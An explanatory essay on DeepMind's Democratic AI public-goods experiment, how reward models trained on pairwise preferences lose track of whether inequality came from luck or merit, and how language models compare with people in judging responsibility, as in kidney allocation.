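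Whether it pays to contribute depends on how the referee divides the fund. Each contributed coin grows to 1.6 coins. If the referee always divides the fund equally, each player gets 0.4 of a coin back, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. A selfish player would therefore keep everything, even though players with equal endowments would all be better off if everyone contributed everything.

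The researchers recruited players in the United Kingdom and the United States from online platforms for small jobs. Each group first played 10 rounds with equal shares and no referee, then 10 rounds under one referee and 10 under another. The players then voted for the referee they preferred. Each referee's chance of running four final rounds equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. The game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8.

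Players had to learn each rule from experience. In DeepMind's summary of the study, Koster and colleagues say players knew only that referee A divided the fund in one set of rounds and referee B in the other.

### Three ways to divide the fund

The AI competed with three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player contributed, so nobody gains or loses from anyone else's choice. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. Koster and colleagues cite Dworkin for the underlying idea that people are accountable for what they do but not for the advantages they start with.

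Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player contributes 5 coins and the tail players contribute everything, so the fund is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed, which is 0.5 for the head player and 1 for each tail player. These fractions add up to 3.5, so the head player gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund and each tail player gets 1/3.5.

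| Rule | Paid to the head player | Paid to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The tail players kept nothing, so their payouts are also their totals. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player ends the round with less than the 10 coins they could have kept by contributing nothing.

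All three rules come from one formula with two settings, v and w. Let c be a player's contribution, f the fraction of their endowment it represents, and c′ and f′ the averages of these for the other three players. Let C be the group's total contribution, F the sum of the four fractions, and r the growth factor of 1.6. The player's payout is

v × relative payout + (1 − v) × absolute payout

where

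- absolute payout = r × [wc + (1 − w)c′]
- relative payout = r × (C/F) × [wf + (1 − w)f′]

The setting w determines how much a payout depends on the player's own contribution versus other players', and v determines whether contributions count in coins or as fractions of endowments. With w = 1, the formula gives the libertarian rule if v = 0 and the liberal egalitarian rule if v = 1. With w = 1/4, all four players' contributions count equally towards each payout, which gives the strict egalitarian rule whatever v is. Other settings give compromises. In the example, w = 1 and v = 1/2 would pay the head player about 5.9 coins and each tail player about 7.1.

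### How the rules changed what people contributed

A popular rule has to keep the fund large and divide it in a way people like. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, as they usually do in such games. They rose under the libertarian rule, but that rule left a large gap between head and tail players. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute more, while head players with poorer partners did not. Head players also contributed less when tail players had smaller endowments.

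Arithmetic can explain much of the head players' reluctance. If everyone contributes everything, all four fractions are 1, so the liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund equally and completely erases the difference in endowments. The head player would then receive these amounts:

| Each tail player's endowment | Head player's total if everyone contributes everything | Head player's total from contributing nothing |
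|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 8 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 10 |

Under the rule that does most to undo a random advantage, a selfish head player in the two most unequal conditions does better by keeping all 10 coins than by contributing. The head player therefore has a reason to withdraw, which leaves less money for the tail players too.

### Training on simulated voters

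Training the AI took far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues first built simulated players. They used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to train neural networks that predicted how many coins a person would contribute next, given everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. They then checked the predictions against the choices of 384 new people.

The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was *relative payout*, the amount the referee paid them divided by their endowment. The researchers therefore set the chance that a simulated player would vote for rule A over rule B at

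1/(1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the player's total relative payout under A minus the total under B. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with relative payout in place of a learned score.

For example, suppose players voted only on the round described above. A tail player's relative payout is 7.8/4 ≈ 1.94 under the liberal egalitarian rule and 6.4/4 = 1.6 under the libertarian rule. The tail player would therefore have a 62% chance of voting for the liberal egalitarian rule. The head player's relative payouts under the same two rules are 0.39 and 0.8, so the head player would have a 36% chance of voting for the liberal egalitarian rule.

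Under this formula, it takes fewer coins to win votes from players with small endowments. One extra coin raises relative payout by 0.5 for a player who started with 2 coins, but by only 0.1 for one who started with 10. Tail players also outnumber head players three to one. Training for these votes therefore favours paying the tail players, up to the point where head players contribute so little that everyone is worse off. The formula also ignores the coins that players keep, although real players could spend them.

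A separate neural network set the payouts. In each round, it received 12 numbers: the four players' endowments, contributions and fractions contributed. It then produced four shares that added up to the whole fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds, and the order in which the players were listed did not affect their shares.

The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward was the number of simulated votes the network won against a rival rule. Each of the 10,000 training steps simulated 512 games under each rule and counted 2,048 votes. The network therefore learned to maximize its total votes across all groups, which is slightly different from winning a majority in as many groups as possible.

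To choose the rival, Koster and colleagues had the simulated players vote in a tournament between rules from their formula. The liberal egalitarian rule won, with 53.3% of votes against the libertarian rule and 50.6% against an even mixture of the two, according to the supplement to their preprint.

Endowments entered the training in several ways. The fraction contributed was one of the system's inputs, the simulated votes depended on payouts relative to endowments, and the rival paid people according to the fraction they contributed. It is therefore not very surprising that the AI ended up with a rule of the same general kind. But the researchers had based the voting formula on real votes and then tested the result on new people, so they did not simply assume that people would like such a rule.

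### The rule it found

The AI's rule treats generous players much as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it is much harsher on players who hold back. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a mixture of progressive redistribution and stern treatment of free riders, ideas from opposite ends of the political spectrum. The head player in the example, who contributed exactly half of the endowment, would be close to the point below which the AI paid almost nothing.

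The harsh treatment helps with the problem that the liberal egalitarian rule creates, because a head player who contributes only a few coins gets almost none of them back. Such a player can still opt out and keep all 10 coins, but anyone who wants a worthwhile share of the fund has to contribute a substantial part of their endowment.

The AI also departed from the standard rules when everyone had 10 coins. Selfish, fully informed players would then contribute everything under the libertarian rule, leaving little room for improvement. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the AI paid high contributors even more than the libertarian rule does, and suggest that this helped people learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile. Part of the AI's popularity may therefore come from helping people learn the game, which has nothing to do with whether they deserved their endowments.

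### How people voted

New players, who had not taken part in the training, then voted between the AI's rule and each alternative. The table shows the AI's share of the vote in each endowment condition. The last column shows its share against a version trained on selfish simulated players.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the version trained on selfish players |
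|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

Overall, the AI won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% against the libertarian rule. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was smaller. The published article gives 951 votes out of 1,744, or 54.5%, but the votes by condition add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The larger total also matches the number of participants. (The article's text gives a slightly different range across conditions for the strict egalitarian comparison, 56.0% to 67.0%.)

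Differences of a few points between conditions probably mean little. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because contributing a larger fraction is the same as contributing more coins. Yet the AI won 59.9% of votes against one and 64.5% against the other, a gap that most likely comes from chance differences between the groups of players.

The AI did worst when a random draw had created the widest gap. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, it won 162 of 372 votes (43.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. This would be significantly below half if the votes were independent (p ≈ 0.01), but they were not, because players in the same group shared the same experience. When Koster and colleagues pooled these votes with those from endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the AI won 47.4%, and they found no reliable difference between the two rules.

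This result differed from the simulations, where the AI won 51.3% of the vote in the most unequal condition. One possible explanation is that tail players with 2 coins could contribute only zero, one or two, so anyone who wanted to hold back a little had to contribute half and risk a low payout. Koster and colleagues also note that, in their simulations, the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best available for these endowments. The AI could therefore at most equal that rule, and it may have lost votes by treating low contributors more harshly.

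The comparison with the strict egalitarian rule has a different weakness. The screen showed players' "original" earnings under equal division, then their earnings after the referee's actions. A strict egalitarian referee left these unchanged, so it appeared to do nothing, and some people may have voted for the referee that seemed to be doing its job. In other experiments, presenting one split as the starting point strongly affected how people divided money. Koster and colleagues ran a check in which players also experienced a block of libertarian rounds before the referees, and the AI remained more popular in every condition they tested. But that check would not remove the effect of labelling equal shares as the original earnings.

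### Selfish players and human referees

If people vote mostly for whatever earns them money, a developer might not need human data. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second system on simulated players that adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own earnings. These players used the same voting formula as the human-like ones and differed only in how they contributed.

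People preferred the original AI to this second version by 57.2% to 42.8%. When endowments were unequal, the second version paid mainly the tail players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When endowments were equal, the two versions behaved almost identically, and the original AI got 47.9% of the votes.

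Training on human behaviour thus helped mainly where one person had more than the others. Tail players also had a selfish reason to dislike the second rule, since it left less money for them to share, so the result does not show that people rejected it as unfair to the head player.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with human referees for votes. The researchers recruited 61 former players and trained them for up to an hour to win votes by dividing the fund among simulated players. These referees then ran games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 per vote. Of the 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI. The players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers delayed the AI's decisions so that its speed would not reveal which referee it was or save players time.

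The human referees were less willing than the AI to give the head player a low payout. They also gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of a small endowment. This resembles Andre's finding that spectators paid workers for completed tasks without allowing for how low pay had discouraged them. The similarity is loose because the referees were trying to win votes, not to do what they thought was fair. They had also practised on only three games, while the AI had trained on millions.

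### What the random draw contributed

Koster and colleagues describe the assignment of endowments as "entirely random". The order in which people joined a game did not affect who became the head player.

It is less clear what the players believed about the source of their endowments. The researchers told each player that their endowment would stay the same in every round, and the results screen showed how many coins each person had kept and contributed. But Koster and colleagues do not report telling players how the endowments had been set. Most players could probably guess that they had not earned their endowments, which arrived before anyone had made a choice, whereas spectators in the $6 experiments were clearly told how the inequality arose.

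The system could not tell how players had got their endowments. It received a head player's endowment only as the number 10, and would have received the same number if that player had won the coins in a quiz or inherited them from an earlier group. Given the same 12 numbers, it would always pay out the same shares, even if people who had earned their endowments would have voted differently. It therefore cannot have learned that random advantages deserve different treatment from earned ones, because it never encountered an earned one and could not have recognised it.

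The votes are also hard to interpret as judgements about luck. After voting, players answered seven questions about the referees, including which would be fairer and which would be better for everyone. Most answers were related to how people had voted, but by far the strongest predictor was which referee a person expected to be better for them individually. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". Because people answered after voting, some may have been justifying their choice, but this would more naturally lead them to exaggerate fairness than self-interest.

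Self-interest alone can explain why tail players would prefer the liberal egalitarian rule to the libertarian one. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and three tail players have 4 each, and the tail players contribute everything. Under the libertarian rule, each tail player gets 6.4 coins whatever the head player does. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, each gets 6.4 coins if the head player contributes nothing, 7.8 if the head player contributes 5, and 8.8 if the head player contributes 10. So each tail player does better under the liberal egalitarian rule if the head player contributes anything, and no worse otherwise, wherever the head player's extra coins came from.

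The importance of relative payout could reflect more than selfishness. Someone who started with 2 coins and received 4 might feel better treated than someone who started with 10 and received 5, but a selfish player who counted only coins would prefer to receive 5. Relative payout was the only measure that predicted real players' votes in the comparisons with all four rivals. Koster and colleagues call it the strongest predictor in every case, although the number of coins received had a larger t-statistic in the comparisons with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules.

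But the method of payment may partly explain why relative payout predicted votes. To keep the stakes similar across groups, the researchers made each coin worth more money when the group's endowments were smaller. A group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins had 16 in total, compared with 40 in a group where everyone had 10. If the adjustment was proportional, a coin was worth two and a half times as much in the poorer group. Dividing payouts by endowments partly corrects for this difference in coin value, so relative payout could predict votes well even if people cared only about their earnings in pounds.

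The players were also a convenience sample, and the researchers collected no information about their age, politics or income. In the reporting summary published with the article, Koster and colleagues say that they make no claims about any particular population and that the experiment demonstrates a method that could capture the behaviour of any group. This is reasonable, since the study shows that an AI can find a rule that people will vote for in a game with real money. By design, a random draw left most of the voters with smaller endowments, so the outvoted minority was the better-off one.

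### Later experiments of the same kind

Soon afterwards, *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, introduced a method that doesn't need a rival rule designed by researchers, one of the choices that had shaped the original result. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that the method starts with a random rule. People play two games under the same rule and vote for the one they preferred, and the votes differ because chance makes the games turn out differently. The researchers use these data to build simulated players, train a new rule to win more of the simulated players' votes, and repeat the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the method produced a rule more popular than strong hand-designed alternatives.

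This makes it less likely that the original AI succeeded only because its designers picked a helpful rival. But the voters in the newer method are still players with money at stake, so the method doesn't separate their interests from their views about luck.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to maximise the total amount that four players took home from a shared pool, rather than to win votes. In each round, the AI gave players money from the pool, and they chose how much to return. Returned money grew by 40%, but the game ended if the pool ran out. No player had a permanently larger endowment, so differences between players came from their own choices and the AI's responses.

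In that game, equal allocations usually led people to return too little, and the pool collapsed. Allocations in proportion to what people had last returned kept more money in the pool, but a player who once returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never recover. The AI typically cut such players off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Players earned about 150% more under the AI than under the best standard rule, and their earnings were less unequal than under proportional allocation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, a 2026 simulation study, reports a similar trade-off, in which equal shares weaken the incentive to contribute and proportional shares amplify early advantages.

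The 2025 experiments also show why the money players earn is a poor substitute for their opinions. After studying the AI, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that pays in proportion to contributions when the pool is low and more equally when it is nearly full. Players earned somewhat more with a retrained AI than with this rule, but they considered the rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. However, the researchers had explained the rule properly and told players only the AI's goal, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

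People can also vote on the shares directly, without an AI inferring their preferences. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 groups of five play an investment game for 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units per round, and whatever they put into the common fund doubled. In some groups, players voted each round on whether the fund should go to those who had contributed at least the group average, to those who had contributed no more than the average, or to everyone equally.

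When voting was free, most votes were for rewarding the higher contributors. Contributions averaged 6.99 units, compared with 3.88 in groups that had no vote and always divided the fund equally. Since everyone started with the same amount, voters could reward the largest contributors without also rewarding a lucky start. In a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the same vote could give the whole fund to the head player, who had contributed only 3 of 10 coins, and nothing to tail players who had contributed everything they had.

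Salahshour and colleagues also charged some groups for voting. Players abstained 2.4% of the time when a vote was free, 26.7% when it cost one unit and 40.0% when it cost three. Average contributions fell to 6.44 units when a vote cost one unit and 5.12 when it cost three. The people who still voted did not become noticeably more likely to favor rewarding low contributors. But people who often voted to reward contributors also tended to contribute the most, so a developer who collected votes that took money or effort to cast would be learning from voters who differed from the group as a whole.

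## What happens when training data leave out where the inequality came from?

If raters knew the source of every inequality they judged but the training data do not record it, the reward model learns a single answer for luck and merit. That answer reflects the average of the raters' judgements, so it depends on how many of the cases involved luck. The finished system can then favour a division that most people would reject when the inequality was earned, or when it came from luck, even though every rater was consistent.

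### What a reward model learns from pairs

In the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, the difference between two responses' scores gives the chance that a person prefers one of them. Each score depends on the prompt as well as the response. With x for the prompt, A and B for the responses and r for the score, the formula is

P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. For a single pair, if a share s of raters pick A, the fitted score for A minus the fitted score for B is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 1.39 if 80% pick A.

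According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), pairwise comparison data encode the share of people who prefer one response to another, given the recorded prompt. More data make the estimate of that share more precise, but they cannot add a fact to the prompt. Suppose raters learn whether a lottery or a contest decided who got the $6, but the developer stores only "One worker has $6 and the other has nothing. How should they divide it?" The model then receives the same prompt in both cases, so it has to give an even split the same score.

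Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem *hidden context*, meaning any information that affects people's feedback but that the model does not receive. It includes facts that only the rater can see, such as the source of an inequality. It also includes who the rater is, so a rater's view of fairness is usually hidden too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly hurts those who need the money. Each comparison records which answer a user preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to that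 user. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that if a feature of the prompt raises or lowers the value of every response equally, it cancels out of the comparison. If raters liked every possible split less by the same amount after a lottery, leaving the lottery out of the training data would do no harm. But the source of the inequality changes which split a meritocrat prefers, so it does not cancel.

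### When the majority reverses

An illustrative population shows how much this can matter. Suppose 50% of raters are meritocrats, 30% are egalitarians and 20% are libertarians, and they choose between splitting the $6 evenly and leaving it alone. After a lottery, the meritocrats and egalitarians equalise, which makes 80%. After a contest, only the egalitarians do, which makes 30%. If a fraction q of the training cases come from luck, the share of all judgements in favour of equalising is

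80% × q + 30% × (1 − q) = 30% + 50% × q

This passes one half at q = 0.4. The table compares the best rule that ignores the source of inequality with a rule that equalises luck-based gaps and leaves merit-based ones unchanged, assuming the system is later applied to the same mix of cases.

| Luck cases (q) | Judgements for equalising | Source-blind rule | Judgements it matches | Judgements a source-aware rule matches |
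|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Leave the gap | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% | Leave the gap | 60% | 72% |
| 40% | 50% | Either | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 55% | Equalise | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 70% | Equalise | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | Equalise | 80% | 80% |

Below 40%, the source-blind rule is identical to the libertarian one, which only a fifth of the raters hold, and above 40% it is identical to the egalitarian one. It can never follow the view of the meritocrats, who are half of the population, because that requires knowing where the inequality came from.

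The result is worse if the system is later used on a different mix of cases. For example, a company might train it on equal numbers of luck and merit cases, then use it to divide performance bonuses. The system would equalise all the bonuses and match only 30% of judgements, fewer than it would match by choosing at random.

The reversal point depends on the population. It comes where q = (50% − the share who equalise a merit-based gap) / the source effect. With the shares of even splits that Almás and colleagues measured, pooled Norwegian judgements would favour equalising once luck caused the gap in about 34% of cases, while pooled American judgements would do so only at about 91%. This is a rough guide because it treats everybody who chose another split as opposing equalisation. Two developers with identical cases could end up with opposite rules because they hired raters in different countries.

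With more than two options, the result also depends on which alternatives are compared. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, studied a popular method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Training favours medium summaries, although both long and short ones give users more value on average. A $4/$2 split could win in the same way. In another example, raising the share of a third response among the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed the ranking of the other two. They show that this sensitivity remains even with unlimited data.

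### Consistent people who look unreliable

A developer who notices that raters disagree may try to correct for careless ones. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard formula assumes that all raters share the same preferences. One common extension gives each rater a reliability setting, β, which multiplies the difference between scores. A high β means the rater's choices closely follow the model's ranking, and a β of zero means they look like coin tosses.

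If the training data leave out the source of the inequality, meritocrats' choices can look random. When luck causes the inequality in half of the cases, a meritocrat equalises in that half, but the stored prompts don't show which cases those were. An egalitarian always equalises and so looks perfectly reliable. A developer who gave more weight to raters who looked reliable would therefore give less weight to the meritocrats, who had paid the most attention to the facts.

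Asking people the same question twice can help to separate noise from real disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50–50 result in anonymous either/or votes fits three very different situations. Everyone may be choosing at random, the population may contain two firm camps, or everyone may want neither option and be picking one because they have to. Repeated questions to the same person reveal how much of the disagreement lasts, and an option to abstain reveals how many people want neither answer. Their formula for lasting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

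2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

But asking the same person twice can mislead if the source changes between the two questions. In the illustrative population at q = 0.4, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time. If the same person sees the stored prompt twice, with the source drawn afresh each time, the two answers differ 24% of the time. All of these changes come from meritocrats, who make up half of the population and change their answer in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of repetitions. The developer would count these changes as noise, even though nobody in this population would change their answer if the source stayed the same.

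### Would voters choose differently if endowments were earned?

Democratic AI is a special case in which q is 100%, because all of its endowments were random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that a developer can learn a feature's effect without further assumptions only if the data include examples of each value the feature can take.

The AI's rule is based on the fraction of their endowment that each player contributes, which treats the endowment as unearned. Suppose one player earned 10 coins in a quiz, the other three earned 4 each, and everybody contributes everything. The fund grows to 35.2 coins. If the referee pays people by the fraction they contributed, each gets 8.8, so the quiz winner gets back less than they put in. If the referee pays by the number of coins contributed, the winner gets 16 and the others get 6.4 each. Many meritocrats would accept equal payouts if the endowments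 had been drawn at random, but reject them after a quiz.

The players might vote for it anyway, because it suits the poorer majority. If they vote to increase their own earnings, recording the source of the inequality would hardly change what the AI learns.

*Equality, Equity and Incentives* (Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues, 2010) reports the closest human test. In each group of three, one player received 5 tokens every round, another 10 and the third 15, depending on either quiz results or chance. Tokens put into a common fund doubled. The players voted on how much of the fund to divide in proportion to contributions, with the rest split equally, and the median vote decided. If everyone contributed all their tokens, dividing 30% of the fund by contribution would give them 17, 20 and 23 tokens, while dividing all of it that way would give them 10, 20 and 30.

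Votes mostly followed self-interest, but the poorest and richest players both made some allowance for earned endowments. The poorest players most often voted to divide everything equally, even after a quiz, but on average they wanted slightly more than 30% divided according to contribution after a quiz and slightly less than 20% after a random draw. The richest players voted to divide everything according to contribution 87% of the time after a quiz and 78% after a draw. Contrary to Balafoutas and colleagues' prediction, the middle players, who usually cast the deciding vote, chose full division according to contribution more often after a random draw (59%) than after a quiz (43%).

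A later experiment in the United Kingdom also gives mixed evidence. Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Luck or merit? Inequality and punishment in a public goods game*, had groups with two poor and two rich players vote on a penalty for keeping money out of a common fund. The poor had the most to gain from a strong penalty. These were the average penalty rates that players voted for:

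| Source of the endowments | Poor players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 42% | 25% |
| Performance on a task | 39% | 28% |
| Even chance of either | 34% | 29% |

The difference between poor and rich players was statistically significant only under luck. Chaudhuri and colleagues take this as a sign that the poor tolerate earned inequality better. The evidence for this is weak, because poor players voted for almost the same penalty after luck as after performance, and the tests of whether the source changed the difference between poor and rich were not significant. Under all three sources, groups adopted a penalty high enough to deter selfish players in 29% to 31% of rounds.

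Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2011) found that a concern for fairness was more likely to affect the result of a vote on redistribution when the rich were in the majority. When the poor were in the majority, votes came out as if everyone cared only about their own money.

A poorer majority would therefore probably still vote for dividing by endowment if a quiz determined the endowments, perhaps by a smaller margin. This still needs testing, because Balafoutas's players could not vote for such a rule and Chaudhuri's voted on penalties. A direct test would repeat the Democratic AI game, assign endowments randomly in some groups and by quiz in others, tell the players which applied, and ask spectators to judge the same rules. If only the spectators responded to the source of the endowments, omitting it from the training data would matter little for a system trained on players' votes but a great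 deal for one meant to represent people's views of fairness.

### Recording the source, asking about it and reporting disagreement

The most direct remedy is to record the source of the inequality and include it in the prompt. In the illustrative population with equal numbers of luck and merit cases, the best rule then matches 75% of judgements, up from 55%. The other 25% are judgements by libertarians in luck cases and egalitarians in merit cases, and no further fact about the case would change their minds.

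The label works only if the developer also varies the source deliberately. In ordinary data, features tend to occur together. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, work-related questions nearly always get formal answers, so a model cannot separate a preference for formality from a preference for the topic. Similarly, if every luck case involved a "prize" and every merit case a "bonus", a system could learn to respond to those words rather than to the source. It is safer to show raters cases that differ only in the source.

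Some developers are trying to learn about the rater as well. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. This approach could suit a personal assistant, but it does not settle how to pay two workers who disagree, because they have to share the same $6.

When a new case leaves out the source of the inequality, the system can ask about it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague requests and found that the extra context could change people's conclusions about which AI responses were better. A system dividing money could ask how one worker came to have the $6 before proposing a division. Asking takes little effort and avoids applying a pooled average to a case it doesn't fit. However, the person asked may not know the answer, or may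 have a stake in the outcome and give an answer that serves their own interest.

Reporting disagreement is useful even when nobody recorded the source, because it can reveal that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested these models on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which. The recorded text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% on the combined data, where the raters' criterion was missing.

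The range can also make a system more cautious. When one version scored each response near the bottom of its range, it preferred harmful answers to trick prompts 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%). But it is less clear what caution means when two people are dividing money, since every dollar that protects one of them comes from the other.

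Disagreement over an even split could come from an unrecorded lottery, different views of fairness or a confusing question, so a wide range of answers does not identify the missing fact either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found many sensible reasons for disagreement among raters, including differences in taste and in views on when a chatbot should refuse a request. A developer still has to read the disputed cases to find out why raters disagreed.

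Overall scores can hide such disputes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same responses from six AI models. The two groups reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of items, yet ranked the six models in the same order. A fairness test that reports a single average could likewise hide opposite treatment of earned and unearned gaps, so it should report results separately for each source of inequality.

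### Contested labels and false claims

A developer who labels a quiz winner's advantage "earned" makes a judgement on which raters might disagree, since the winner may have studied hard, gone to a better school or happened to know the answers. Recording what happened, such as "the winner answered more general-knowledge questions", is better because it lets raters decide whether that counts as merit. This reduces the developer's influence, but the developer still chooses which facts to include. Mentioning that the winner had private tutoring, for example, could change raters' judgement.

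A label that affects payments also gives people a reason to lie. If a system leaves all $6 with a worker who earned it but splits a lottery prize evenly, the lucky worker gains $3 by claiming to have earned the money. The other worker gains $3 by claiming that an earned payment was luck. Suppose the developer checks 10% of claims, always detects a lie, corrects the payment, and fines the liar. A worker who cares only about money would still gain on average by lying if the fine were less than $27, since a 10% chance of losing $27 would exactly offset a 90% chance of gaining $3.

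Raters can also misstate their preferences. In the earlier example, 51 people rank $3/$3 first, $4/$2 second and $6/$0 last, while 49 rank $4/$2 first, $6/$0 second and $3/$3 last. Standard training favours $4/$2, which averages 74.5 picks per matchup. If the 51 falsely rank $4/$2 last, its average falls to 49, while $6/$0 averages 50 and $3/$3, their real first choice, wins with 51. Siththaranjan and colleagues traced this incentive to misreport to the Borda count.

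Researchers have begun to design training methods that resist such manipulation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules under which nobody gains by misreporting a preference. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking, so people who lie about their ranking can only hurt themselves. The rule would not stop a worker from lying about how they got the money, because that is a claim about facts, not preferences.

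If nobody can check the source of the inequality, the system can still give a conditional answer. For the illustrative population, it could report that 80% would split the money evenly if it came from luck, and 30% if it came from performance. Someone without a stake in the outcome could then decide whether luck or performance better describes the case.

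## Do language models distinguish earned from unearned disadvantage as people do?

Language models rate people's responsibility for their own misfortune much as humans do, but those ratings affect who gets what only in some settings. When two patients need the same kidney, most models choose between them at random, while most people favour the patient who did nothing to damage their health. When several people ask for charity, models give more to those who were not to blame for their trouble. Both cases differ from dividing $6 between a worker who performed better and one who performed worse.

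Damiano Paoli, of the University of Bologna, has used a language model as the spectator in that kind of experiment, but the public registrations include no figures on how it divided the money. The first study gave ChatGPT-4.1 and a representative group of Americans the same instructions (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Each judged one pair of workers in which the better performer had won extra pay and another in which a random draw had decided who got it. A week later, the same Americans saw splits labelled as made by a person or the AI. They were not told whether merit or luck had decided the extra pay, but they could pay a small fee to find out and change the split. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), they overruled the AI no more often than they overruled humans, and their beliefs about how the AI made its decisions did not affect whether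 they intervened.

Paoli scheduled a second study for August and September 2026, with 300 people and 300 AI agents. Each chooses between a $4/$0 split and a $2/$2 split, once when merit determined the inequality and once when luck did. Paoli plans to report the choices separately for merit and luck, which would allow a direct comparison of how much the source of inequality affects people and AI agents. Until then, the evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation, charity appeals and tasks that didn't explain the inequality.

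### Two patients and one kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides the fullest comparison with people. In its main scenario, two patients need a transplant, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, which can cause kidney failure. Patient A did none of these, and the two are otherwise the same.

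The researchers tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven of these with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, making 19 configurations. Each configuration went through every version of the scenario in 10 separate sessions. The researchers took the scenarios, questions and human answers from a 2024 study by Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues.

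In one set of questions, Patient A had already received the kidney because of Patient B's behaviour. People and models rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible):

| Is Patient B responsible for… | People | Models with extended reasoning | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
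| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

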